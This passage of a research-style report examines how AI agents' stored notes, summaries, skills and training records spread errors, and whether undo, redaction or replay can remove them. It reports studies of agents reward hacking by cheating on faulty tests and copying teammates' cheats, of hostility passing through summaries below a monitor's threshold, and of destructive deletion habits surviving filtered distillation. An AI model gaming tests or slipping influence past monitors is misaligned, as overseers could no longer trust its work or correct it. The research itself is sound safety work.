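# Reversibility in the oversight of AI agents whose outputs shape later actions

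## Agents that act on their own stored outputs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools. It reads files, queries databases, runs code, sends messages and places orders. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with each answer, but an agent acts directly, so its mistakes can cause financial loss or break a process on their own. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats agents as a different kind of risk from earlier generative AI.

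People who oversee agents often let them take reversible actions alone and require them to ask a person about the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds a version of this rule into a five-level scheme. An agent may carry out a fully restorable action and report it afterwards, but it may never permanently destroy information or disclose it to outsiders on its own authority. This rule works only if undoing an action also ends its effects, which is often not the case for an agent that stores notes, summaries, code and plans and rereads them later. Someone can reverse the action that produced a bad note while the agent keeps working from a copy.

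*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, describes the usual agent design as episodic, meaning that the agent takes a task, reasons, calls tools, returns a result and then resets. The reset clears its errors, apart from any effects they had on the outside world. The survey defines an always-on agent as one that keeps a persistent identity across sessions or restarts, maintains durable state of its own that it can change, and can use that state in later actions. An agent can meet this definition without running continuously, for example by waking once a day and reading yesterday's notes. A program that runs continuously but wipes its state between requests does not meet it.

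Such an agent stores much more than memories in the everyday sense. Ding and colleagues list logs of past conversations and tool calls, facts about users and projects, preferences, learned procedures it can run again, records of unfinished tasks, permissions and access tokens, and conditions under which it should act unprompted. They class payments and sent messages separately, as external commitments, because the agent does not own these effects. It should still be able to trace each one to the records that led to it.

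Much of this material comes from the agent itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop that common memory software follows. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related memories. A language model then reads the messages and the related memories and writes new memories: extracted facts, updates to older facts, and session summaries. Later searches bring these back into the model's prompt, and the model writes further memories from them. In one run on a set of long conversations, the model produced 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

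A stored output is anything an agent writes that it or another system can read later. A derived artifact is anything a person or program produces from a stored output, such as a summary of a note or code that follows a plan. Provenance is a record of the inputs each stored item came from. The influence set of a stored output is everything that depends on it, directly or through other items.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

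Restoration means returning a file, record or system to its state before an action. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

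Compensation is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the old state. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of error recovery in computer systems, Colombo and Pace distinguish compensation from rollback by the evidence each leaves. A true rollback leaves no sign of the action or its reversal, whereas a compensation leaves the error on the record and adds a correction. Even if a bank reverses a mistaken transfer without charging a fee, the account still shows two transfers.

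Counterfactual equivalence, the most demanding of the three, requires the system to behave as if the mistaken output had never existed. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) defines it for agents using a hypothetical twin, produced by removing the item from the sequence of everything the agent observed and running the agent forward from the step where the item came in. Recovery is exact if it turns the real agent's final state into the twin's.

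The following notation shows how the meanings differ. Let s be the state before the mistake, a the mistaken output, r the attempt at recovery, and b everything that happened between a and r. The final state is r(b(a(s))).

- Restoration requires r(b(a(s))) = s.
- Counterfactual equivalence requires r(b(a(s))) = b(s).
- Compensation requires only that the people affected accept r(b(a(s))) as good enough.

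If nothing happened after the mistake, b is empty, and restoration and counterfactual equivalence require the same thing. Someone who presses "undo" a second after a typing error is in this situation, which is probably why everyday language has one word for both. Once b contains real work, the two conflict, because going back to s discards that work.

Waghmare and Sufi produced the conflict in a small experiment. An agent edited a text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then tried several ways of removing the agent's edit on four variants of the file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in all four, producing b(s) rather than s. When both edits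 fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

International lawyers have argued over the same distinction. In its commentary on the responsibility of states, the International Law Commission (2001) noted two definitions of restitution: re-establishing the situation before the wrongful act, or establishing the one that would have existed without it. The Commission chose the first, narrower definition because it spares a tribunal the hypothetical inquiry into what would otherwise have happened. Under that definition, restitution alone does not cover an owner's full loss. Someone who gets wrongfully detained goods back still needs compensation for losing the use of them in the meantime. An operator of AI agents faces a similar choice. The earlier state may be stored in a backup, but b(s) never occurred, so somebody has to work it out.

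### One wrong note and six orders

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts, and one supplier lets customers pay 30 days after delivery. The agent misreads an email and stores a note that this supplier requires payment in advance. At the end of the week, it writes a summary of supplier terms that repeats the error. The following week it drafts an order template from the summary, and over the next two weeks it uses the template to send the supplier six orders, each offering payment in advance. An employee then finds the note and deletes it.

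If the employee had found the note on the first day, deleting it would have undone nearly everything. Nothing had read the note yet, so restoration and counterfactual equivalence would have been the same. A copy might still have survived. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory package for agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory to a history table. Such a copy would not harm the purchasing unless something read it.

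Once the weekly summary exists, deleting the note doesn't remove the error, because the agent can still find it in the summary. In the tests in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deleting the memory record reduced leakage no more than doing nothing. The employee could delete the summary too, but that would also delete the correct terms of other suppliers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that removing one message may mean removing an entire summary, and proposes a provenance graph that records which messages went into each summary. With such a graph, the employee would at least know which summary to rewrite.

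The template is harder to spot because its payment clause reads like any other and doesn't show where it came from. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes content residue, which remains readable, from behavioral residue, which still influences decisions, and derivational residue, from which someone could reconstruct the deleted information. The template has the first two kinds, because the error is still readable in it and affects every new order. The employee also can't safely restore an older version, because that could erase a colleague's later correction to the delivery address.

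Deleting the note, the summary and the template does not undo the six orders. The orders are outside commitments, effects that the operator cannot recall. Colombo and Pace describe a closely similar case in a bookshop. The shop can roll an order back while only its own computers are involved. Once it has placed a shipping order, it has to put things right through further dealings with the shipping agent, whose system it cannot access.

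The orders may also be at different stages. Suppose each one is legally an offer and the United Nations convention on international sales of goods applies. Under CISG-online's *Art. 15 CISG*, the manufacturer can withdraw an offer if the withdrawal reaches the supplier before or with the offer. After that, under CISG-online's *Art. 16 CISG*, it can still revoke the offer if the revocation arrives before the supplier dispatches an acceptance, unless the offer indicates that it is irrevocable or the supplier has reasonably relied on it as irrevocable and acted on that. So the manufacturer might be able to revoke the sixth order with one message, while the supplier may have already accepted the first, received the money and bought materials with it. The manufacturer could then only ask for a refund or a credit for the first order. Even a full refund would not achieve counterfactual equivalence,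 because the supplier now knows that this customer will pay in advance.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences and not only by its commands. An entry reading "order six revoked, order one paid and binding" would be more useful to the manufacturer than "note deleted", which would be true but almost uninformative.

### How rarely agents can roll back

Ding and colleagues looked for research on repairs of this kind. They coded 435 works by which stages of an agent's state handling each one addresses. Retrieval appeared in 269 works and writing in 200, but forgetting appeared in only 66 and rollback, which they call the rarest capability, in 27 (about 6 percent). None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

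The 27 also mix three operations. Internal-state rollback reverts a stored fact or a summary. Workflow rollback compensates for a multi-step task that stopped partway, as when the purchasing agent has reserved a budget for an order but not yet sent it. External-effect rollback tries to undo an action that has already affected the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the total of 27 almost certainly too high for external effects, the kind that matters most. They explain that preparation for rollback has to begin before anyone needs it. If the agent does not record which note and template led to the fourth order when it sends that order, nobody can later trace the order from the bad note.

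These figures cover published research, and companies may run recovery tools that no paper mentions. The survey includes a selection of works rather than the whole field. A second coder who labelled a sample of 236 works agreed with the first on stages at a rate of 0.82. The searches specifically targeted work on rollback, so the choice of where to search is unlikely to explain its scarcity. The count is already slightly out of date because several papers on recovery appeared between September and November 2026.

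Ding and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading, which is that rollback may be rare because most of what agents store is disposable, and a wrong preference or an outdated plan only needs to be overwritten. They accept this for short-lived state, but reply that many deployed agents accumulate credentials, lasting preferences and task ledgers whose corruption carries over from one session to the next. Both points seem to apply to the purchasing note. Overwriting it with the right terms would have been a complete repair on the first day, but three weeks later the same correction would have left the summary, the template and six orders unchanged.

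### A property of the action or of its circumstances

Much of the guidance on agents sorts actions by type. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletions and sent communications as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions most exactly in *Revisable by Design*. They divide them into idempotent actions, which leave the world unchanged (reading a file), reversible actions, which have an exact inverse (creating a file, which deletion undoes), compensable actions (sending an email, which a correction can follow) and irreversible actions (a settled payment). Developers can then work out what share of an agent's tools is idempotent or reversible before the agent starts. Zhai, Li and Wang add that the agent's internal state (its context and beliefs) can always be rolled back by cutting the context off at an earlier point.

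This has a practical advantage, since a system that decides whether to ask a human needs to know whether an action is reversible before it happens. For some actions, the type alone is enough to determine this. Zhai and colleagues point out, for example, that a better planner still can't unsend a delivered email.

The problem is the definition of a reversible action, which requires an inverse such that doing a and then its inverse leads back to s. Storing the purchasing note meets this definition, because deleting a file inverts creating it. But the definition doesn't account for b, the events between the action and its inverse. Once the agent has written its summary, deleting the note produces neither s nor b(s), the state b would have led to if the note had never been stored.

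Zhai and colleagues' algorithm handles a single run. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, then reverses or compensates for the steps from there on. This works as long as one log contains everything that followed, as it does in their test scenarios, which have 12 to 15 steps and use simulated tools. But the purchasing note has consequences in other sessions, in a template that coworkers edit and on the supplier's computers, and cutting off the context of today's session does not undo them.

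Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests also show that an action can be recoverable in one setting and unrecoverable in another. When they closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain form field came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tried but not in Safari, while unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three. Undoing a commit (a saved change) in the version-control system Git worked in the ordinary case, but after a colleague had added a commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its original condition but also erased a row that someone had since added. The researchers picked these cases to test particular claims, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

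*POLAR* (2026), which scores an agent's tool calls before they run, credits earlier research with making reversibility a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. A finer scale is an improvement, but the fourth order would still need one score before the supplier accepts it and a different one afterwards. *Task-State Governance* (2026) comes closer to addressing this with a system for agents that operate ordinary applications. When a user asks for a rollback, the system uses the history of committed actions to preview which steps it can restore and mark the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. Its stated aim is to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

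The evidence so far suggests that the reversibility of any output that something else may read depends on the time, the output's dependents and the available recovery tools, not on the action alone. If an operator labels "store a note" as reversible once and lets the agent do it freely from then on, the label is at best a forecast of what the operator could undo immediately afterwards, and it goes out of date as the influence set grows. An operator who wants an output to stay reversible has to take steps to keep it so, usually by waiting. Waiting has drawbacks, but it lets the operator use later information before taking an irreversible step, a benefit close to what economists call quasi-option value.

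## How a stored output changes later behaviour

A stored output has no effect until someone or something uses it. An agent can reread it, summarise it or turn it into a procedure. Other agents can copy it, and developers can train a new model on it. Once the purchasing agent had reread its note about advance payment, the error could spread in several of these ways.

### Tracing what depends on an output

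The influence set is easiest to define with a provenance graph. Draw an arrow from item u to item v whenever a person or program made v with u as an input. The influence set of an output o is then everything reachable from o by following the arrows:

I(o) = {v : a path of one or more arrows leads from o to v}

For the purchasing agent, the arrows run as follows:

- from the supplier's email to the note
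- from the note, and from the notes on other suppliers, to the weekly summary
- from the summary, and from a colleague's corrected delivery address, to the order template
- from the template to each of the six orders

The note's influence set has eight members: the summary, the template and the six orders. The email isn't in the set, because no arrow leads from the note to it. The notes on other suppliers aren't in it either, although the summary that draws on them is. If the agent reads the summary while preparing a cash forecast, the forecast joins the set, and so does anything the agent later writes from it.

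*Forget the Lineage* compares two rules for deciding what counts as an input to a stored item. The "sound" rule counts everything the model had in view when it wrote the item. The "attributed" rule counts only the three items in view that are closest in meaning to the new text, by a numerical measure. The paper proves that under the sound rule, nothing outside the influence set (the items traced back to the original output) can depend on that output, as long as no other source carries the same information. The attributed rule offers no such guarantee, and in a test with 35 planted secrets it missed three whose topic the model had worked into a summary.

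The sound rule produces very large influence sets. In the run on long conversations described earlier, a turn's set held 58.2 memories on average, compared with 2.5 under the attributed rule. The sets of a random 1 percent of turns together included 74.8 percent of all memories. This happened mainly because the model read whole sessions, along with summaries of earlier ones, before it wrote anything. When the same model worked from four turns at a time and saw no earlier memories, the sets of 1 percent of turns included only 3.9 percent of memories. The paper approximates the probability that a memory depends on no bad turns as (1 − p)^f, where p is the share of turns that are bad and f is the number of turns the memory depends on. With p at 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent when f is 100 and 96 percent when f is four.

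An arrow shows only that one item could have affected another. The cash forecast, for example, might not use the payment terms at all. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* likewise states that the links in its own dependency graphs do not establish causation. An operator's graph can also miss real effects, for instance if an employee reads the summary and then agrees to advance payment over the phone. The operator can therefore use the influence set to decide where to look, but needs experiments to find out how much changed.

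### Rereading and summarizing

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested how one agent's hostility affects later agents' messages. They simulated online discussions in which several agents replied to a post, and ran each discussion twice, instructing the first agent to reply to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other. They gave the later agents neutral instructions and kept everything else the same, so any difference in the later messages came from the first agent. They ran 200 of these pairs with GPT-4o mini. They scored each message from 0 to 1 using Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

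Direct rereading had the largest effect. The later agents' messages scored 0.268 higher on average in the hostile version when the agents could read the whole discussion, and 0.166 higher when they saw only the message they were answering.

In another setup, a model kept a running summary of the discussion, and each agent saw this summary and the message it was answering. Every summary scored below 0.5, the usual threshold, so a monitor using it would have passed them all. In the hostile version, the summaries averaged 0.085, but the next messages averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the neutral version. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. For example, a summary might mention a heated discussion with strong disagreement. Such a summary contains no insult but may still lead the next agent to respond with hostility.

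Their measure, the sub-threshold propagation gap, compares only cases that a monitor would have let through. For a threshold τ, it is

SPG(τ) = E[toxicity of the next message | summary below τ, hostile version] − E[toxicity of the next message | summary below τ, neutral version]

where E stands for the average. Here the gap was 0.140, and it stayed clearly positive when the researchers lowered the threshold as far as 0.03.

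That figure overstates the effect of the summaries alone, because the agents also saw the preceding message, which could be hostile. With only the summary, the gap was 0.097, and the average over all messages from the later agents rose by just 0.012. The gap was 0.049 in discussions that branched. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.008, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The effect was also uneven. In the main setup, about one later message in twenty scored 0.93 or higher in the hostile version, so a few openly abusive replies probably account for much of the difference.

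The researchers also tried cleaning the text at different points. When they rewrote the finished summaries, a gap of 0.086 remained. When they redacted or rewrote toxic messages before they entered the record and the summary, the gap fell below 0.001. Their explanation is that a raw insult scores far above the threshold and triggers the cleaning, while a summary drops the insult but keeps the sense of conflict, which the classifier misses. This is plausible, but the early cleaning also changed the message that the next agent read directly, so its timing may not explain the whole improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, both gaps were close to zero, and cleaning the summaries left a slightly smaller gap (0.003) than cleaning the messages (0.005).

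Laundering leaves behavioral residue but little content residue, the easier kind to find. In *Forget the Lineage*, the model copied 14 of the 35 planted secrets, such as door codes, exactly into its own memories, where a text search would find them. The experiment also produced derivational residue. Memory software stores a list of numbers for each memory so that it can search by meaning. After making the original messages unreadable, the researchers could still use the numbers for the surviving memories to pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates in eight cases.

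Suppose the purchasing summary had left out the payment terms and described the supplier only as "anxious about getting paid". An employee who searched for "advance payment" would find nothing, but the agent might still offer to pay the supplier in advance.

Storage can also make a claim look more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made agents rely on the claim less, so the wording probably had some effect of its own. An agent could similarly record a supplier's "we may ask for advance payment" as "requires advance payment", and a later reader of the note would have no reason to check.

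### Learned procedures

Some agents write instructions for themselves after finishing a task. An error in one of these instructions can affect many tasks, as well as the next instructions the agent writes.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through five rounds of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. After each round, a model turned the agent's attempts into short written skills, with access to all the earlier ones. The collection grew from 35 skills to 179. The agent's success rate rose from 48 percent in the first round to 62 percent in the third, then fell to 50 percent in the fifth.

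A faulty skill on Git conflicts from the third round led to two more in the fourth, on merging and rebasing. When the researchers removed the original, the other two stayed, and the agent kept failing four of the seven Git tasks in a separate test set. A skill can contain bad advice from an earlier one with no record of where it came from.

To see how much of the decline came from such descendants, Shang and colleagues first deleted the eight skills they had identified as harmful sources, which recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting everything derived from those skills as well recovered a total of 6.7 points. The 5-point difference is a very rough estimate of the damage done through the influence set, since the agent attempted 50 tasks three times each and 5 points is only seven or eight of those 150 attempts.

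Shang and colleagues say that no later cleanup could recover the remaining loss, which seems too strong. Restoring a saved copy of the collection from the third round would presumably have brought the success rate back to about 62 percent, but it would also have erased every skill the agent had learned since. This is the same conflict between restoration and counterfactual equivalence that appeared with the edited text file. Some of the decline may also have come from giving the agent too many instructions at once, whether or not they were faulty.

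### Other agents that copy an output

When agents share a workspace, one agent's output can change what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. An agent here is one session in which a model submitted work. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break their instructions by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

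Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which problem they had. In a more controlled test, Vaid planted the cheats. How far an output spread depended heavily on which model read it. Showing agents one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

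Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) still cheated. In another, the file showed a cheat labeled as accepted, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

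By ordinary standards, the reviewer had dealt with the mistake, since the cheat never counted as finished work and was recorded as wrong. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission to break the rule and a working method for passing a test that no honest solution can pass. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission, but other agents can still read the code and learn the method. Similarly, an operator who marks the purchasing note as "incorrect" but leaves it in the agent's memory is relying on the label to keep the agent from following it.

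Vaid did not test what happens when someone deletes a rejected cheat from the shared file, and lists this as a question for future research. Agents that had already seen the cheat might still use it. In one test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty file, and 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39 percent. Most of the carry-over therefore came from the conversation itself and very little from the notes, which shows that what an agent has seen does not necessarily contaminate what it writes down.

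Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors, with no labels. On the first problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this gap may have other causes, because Vaid assigned only the planted agents to cheat, and a separate experiment found that agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. The spread stopped at the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

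### Training data

Companies often use records of one agent's work to train another. In the provenance graph, this adds arrows from the records to the new model's weights, and from the weights to everything the new model writes. If the manufacturer trained a new purchasing agent on its old orders, every output of that agent would belong to the influence set of the original note, and the set would be too large to help anyone find the error.

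A trait can pass through training even when the records don't visibly contain it. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a "teacher" agent to delete files and accounts. They had it write plans for 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "remove". They then trained a "student" on the remaining records. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the same model without this training. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across the three training runs.

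In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a model on records of agents at work, some of which included harmful actions like slowing down another program without permission. The model leaked confidential information in 24.9 percent of test runs, up from 4.6 percent before training. Removing the harmful steps from the records before training lowered the rate only to 24.6 percent. Training on records that were harmless from the start also increased leaking, to 15.5 percent. The difference of about 9 percentage points between the filtered and harmless records seems to come from the filtered records' harmful origin. Dixit tested a single model and used one version of each test prompt.

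There is also evidence that this kind of transmission is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a stranger version of it, in which a model instructed to love a certain animal generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to favor the same animal. They found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the model's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. In one case, a model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent with no instructions.

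Both of the agent studies used LoRA, so the effects they found might be weaker or absent under full training. But a record of an agent's actions contains much more information about its habits than a list of random numbers does, and the deletion habit persisted in a different setting. When Dang and colleagues let the student's actions take effect over several turns, 33.9 percent of its episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model. For now, it seems reasonable to treat training as a possible route of influence, though nobody can predict its strength well.

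### From planted errors to working systems

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the first error themselves and chose errors that were easy to detect and count. The results show what can happen once a bad output is in place, but not how often a deployed agent produces one or how often anything reads it afterwards. Wang and colleagues' simulated discussions had no tools or long histories, and every problem in Vaid's experiments had a faulty test that honest code could not pass. In a real company, an employee might correct the purchasing summary before anyone uses it, or the agent might never retrieve the note again. But real systems keep records longer and share them more widely, which could make the influence larger than in the experiments.

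The usual performance measures would not settle this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes forgetting as the least-measured part of agent memory and notes that a task can succeed while a deleted fact still shapes the answer. The right parts could arrive on time for all six of the purchasing agent's orders, and a report on completed orders would show nothing wrong. To see the note's effect, the manufacturer would need to compare these orders with the ones the agent would have sent without it. Wang and colleagues could make that comparison because they ran every discussion twice, but the manufacturer has only the orders the agent sent.

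## Removing an output's influence from the agent's own state

The manufacturer may still be able to produce the missing comparison afterward, through replay. If it kept the agent's earlier states and a log of everything the agent received, it can return to the last state before the mistake and rerun the later steps without the mistake. *Forgetting Without Restarting* works out when replay removes an item's influence completely and how much computation that takes.

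### What an exact removal costs

The paper models a running agent as a sequence of states. R(t) is the agent's state after step t. It includes the conversation so far, the agent's working memory, any tool calls it has planned but not yet made, and a cache of the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. At each step the agent receives an input o(t), such as a user's message, a stored memory or the result of a tool call. A function F, which stands for the model and the software around it, turns the previous state and the new input into the next state:

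R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

Suppose a session has T steps and the unwanted item arrives in the input o(τ) at step τ. A hypothetical twin of the agent receives the same inputs, except that its o(τ) lacks the item. Exact removal must put the agent in the state the twin has at step T.

The agent and its twin start in the same state and receive the same inputs before step τ, so F puts them in the same state after every step through τ − 1. If someone saved these states, the operator already has the first part of the twin's history.

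The operator can't safely keep any state recorded from step τ on. Each step reads the whole state before it, so anything the agent writes after seeing the item may depend on it. Much of what it writes may be harmless, but proving that a particular sentence is harmless would require showing which parts of the state the model used to write it. The paper assumes nobody can trace influence that finely.

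The operator therefore restores the state after step τ − 1, removes the item from o(τ), and applies F to each input in turn until step T. The restored state and all the inputs equal the twin's, so every new state does too.

This takes T − τ + 1 steps, and in the worst case no exact method needs fewer. An operator can obtain a state only by looking it up in the records or by computing it with F. If the item changed every state from step τ on, the twin's latest state in the records is R(τ − 1). Each use of F moves the twin forward by one step, so reaching step T takes T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1 uses.

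Suppose the purchasing agent has taken 20 steps and read the supplier's email at step 15. The operator restores the state saved after step 14 and reruns steps 15 to 20, which is 6 steps instead of the 20 needed for a full restart. If the last saved state is from step 10, the replay takes 10 steps and is equally exact. The number of steps to rerun grows with each step the agent takes before someone notices, so the same removal after step 40 would take 26.

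Sometimes the operator can replay fewer steps because the item's influence disappears along the way. If a replayed step produces exactly the recorded state, all later steps will also match the record, so the operator can stop there. This won't happen while the item is still in the transcript, but an agent that carries only a short note from one session to the next might write the same note with or without the item.

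### What replay takes for granted

The proof needs three assumptions:

- F gives the same result whenever it gets the same state and input.
- Every input in the replay is the one the twin would have received.
- The agent has made no outside commitments since step τ.

Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the operator has to switch off this randomness or reuse the same random numbers for replay to reproduce the twin's state. Otherwise, replay can only produce a state that the twin might have reached. In a test with reused random numbers, replay and a full restart gave identical output in all 450 samples.

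The supplier's email was correct, but the purchasing agent misread it. Because the agent is deterministic, rerunning step 15 with the same email would produce the same wrong note. The operator has to change the input, perhaps by adding a line saying that payment is due 30 days after delivery. The proof still holds, because it only requires the two runs to have the same inputs after step τ, but the twin is then an agent that received a clearer email.

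The assumption about inputs works for files and web pages, which the operator can save and show to the agent again, but it works less well for people. Suppose the agent tells an employee at step 16 that the supplier wants advance payment, and the employee replies that the agent should use the deposit account. In the replay, the agent never mentions advance payment but still gets that reply. The paper's list of cases that replay doesn't cover includes human replies that would have been different.

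The assumption about outside commitments is the most restrictive, since companies use agents largely to make them. During replay, the software simulates tool calls that would affect the outside world, so it doesn't send an order twice, but it can't take back an order already sent. If the agent sent its first order at step 18, replay would leave it with a record of ordering on 30-day terms, while the supplier holds an order that promises advance payment. The agent's memory would match the twin's but misdescribe the real order. The operator would have to add a true record of the order, and the agent's state would then no longer match the twin's.

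### Cheaper methods

Replay requires saved states and a full log, so an operator would naturally try simpler methods first. *Forgetting Without Restarting* tested several of these on 280 sessions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In each session the agent received an item, such as a home address, and used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. The researchers then applied each method to a copy of the session and gave the agent a new task. They counted a leak if the item appeared in the agent's answer, tool calls or memory. For 90 of the sessions they also asked six probing questions, such as "what were you told to forget?"

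A separate test checked for influence that leaves no written trace. The agent received a preference against one of two similar providers, the user revoked that preference, and the agent then had to choose between the two. Agents that had never received the preference avoided the provider it named 32 percent of the time.

| Method | Leaks in an ordinary task (range over three test sets) | Leaks under probing | Avoided the provider | Tokens (pieces of text) recomputed |
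|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | not reported | 100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| Redact the source text | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
| Redact the whole transcript and rebuild | 0% | not reported | 100% | 220 |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 32% | 133 |
| Full restart | 0% | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record left the item in the conversation, the summary and the plan. Telling the agent to forget the item seemed to help, but every session leaked it when the researchers asked probing questions. This instruction scored zero only on a set of tasks that never required the item.

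Redaction gave the most misleading result. The researchers removed the original text but kept what the agent had written based on it, and the agent still avoided the provider in 80 percent of the episodes. It never mentioned the revoked preference, so someone searching its output would have concluded that the removal had worked. Redacting the whole transcript did no better until the researchers added the provider's brand name to the list of forbidden words, which lowered the rate to 35 percent, close to that of a clean agent. When they redacted only the source, the rate stayed at 80 percent even with the name on the list. Redaction can apparently work if the operator knows the exact words to remove and removes them from every text derived from the original.

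In another test, deleting the source and everything derived from it, without rerunning anything, stopped the leaks. But the agent's tool calls then differed from the twin's, because the agent lacked summaries and plans that the twin would have had.

Replay matched the full restart in every test, but comparing their token counts overstates replay's saving. The 1,235 tokens are for a restart that recomputes everything. A restart that reused the cached beginning of the session needed 202, and replay saved about a third of that. Even this saving depended on half of the later turns being unrelated to the item, and on the software having a record of which half. The sessions were also short, and the software recorded exactly where the item came in. A company whose agent has run for weeks may have trouble finding step τ.

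### Whether cutting the context is enough

Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's beliefs (its context and the information it has accumulated) from the changes it has made to the world. They claim that cutting the context always rolls back the beliefs, and this method seems simpler than replay.

Within a single session the claim is correct, and the proof for replay explains why. Cutting the context after step 14 puts the purchasing agent in exactly the state its twin had at that point. But the cut has to remove everything that follows. *Forgetting Without Restarting* reports a test that cut only the item itself and kept the cache for the later text. The item still leaked in up to 93 percent of sessions, depending on the test set, and on average the agent's tool calls were further from the twin's than if nothing had been cut.

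A cut also has to go back far enough to remove the output itself. The method of Zhai and colleagues goes back only to just before the first conflicting outside action (an email, a booking, a payment). Suppose the agent saves the wrong note at step 3 and sends an order at step 9, and an employee corrects the payment terms at step 12. The method compensates for the order and cuts the context after step 8, which leaves the note both in the context and on disk. If the agent had sent nothing yet, the method would find no conflict and cut nothing. The agent sees the correction when it plans again and may well follow it, but it isn't guaranteed to.

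The design makes sense for the problem studied, in which users change their minds but the agent's earlier research is still good. In tests, the method threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over, and scored nearly as well for quality (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5). The design assumes that only outside actions can conflict with the user's new wishes. The justification is that the model can work out its reasoning again from valid context, but the context isn't valid if it still contains a wrong note from step 3.

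Stored summaries are a bigger problem. Under Zhai and colleagues' definitions, a saved note is presumably a file and so part of the world, which makes the claim about beliefs true but not very useful. When the next session starts, the software loads the note into the context, and it becomes a belief again. Even if the operator cuts that session back to its first line, the note stays in storage. Cutting works only if the mistake has never left the context, or if the operator also restores the memory store to the same moment. Lin and colleagues describe ChronoMem, a system that restores snapshots of an agent's whole memory but, as usual with this approach, loses correct entries added later.

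Even without a memory store, information can persist after the message that introduced it is cut from the model's context. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* gives the example of a model that sees only the five most recent messages. In message 1, the user says that they live in Paris. The model writes message 4 with message 1 in view, and its answer reflects the location. When it writes message 8, it sees only messages 3 to 7, but its answer still reflects the location because message 4 does.

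### Recording which messages depend on which

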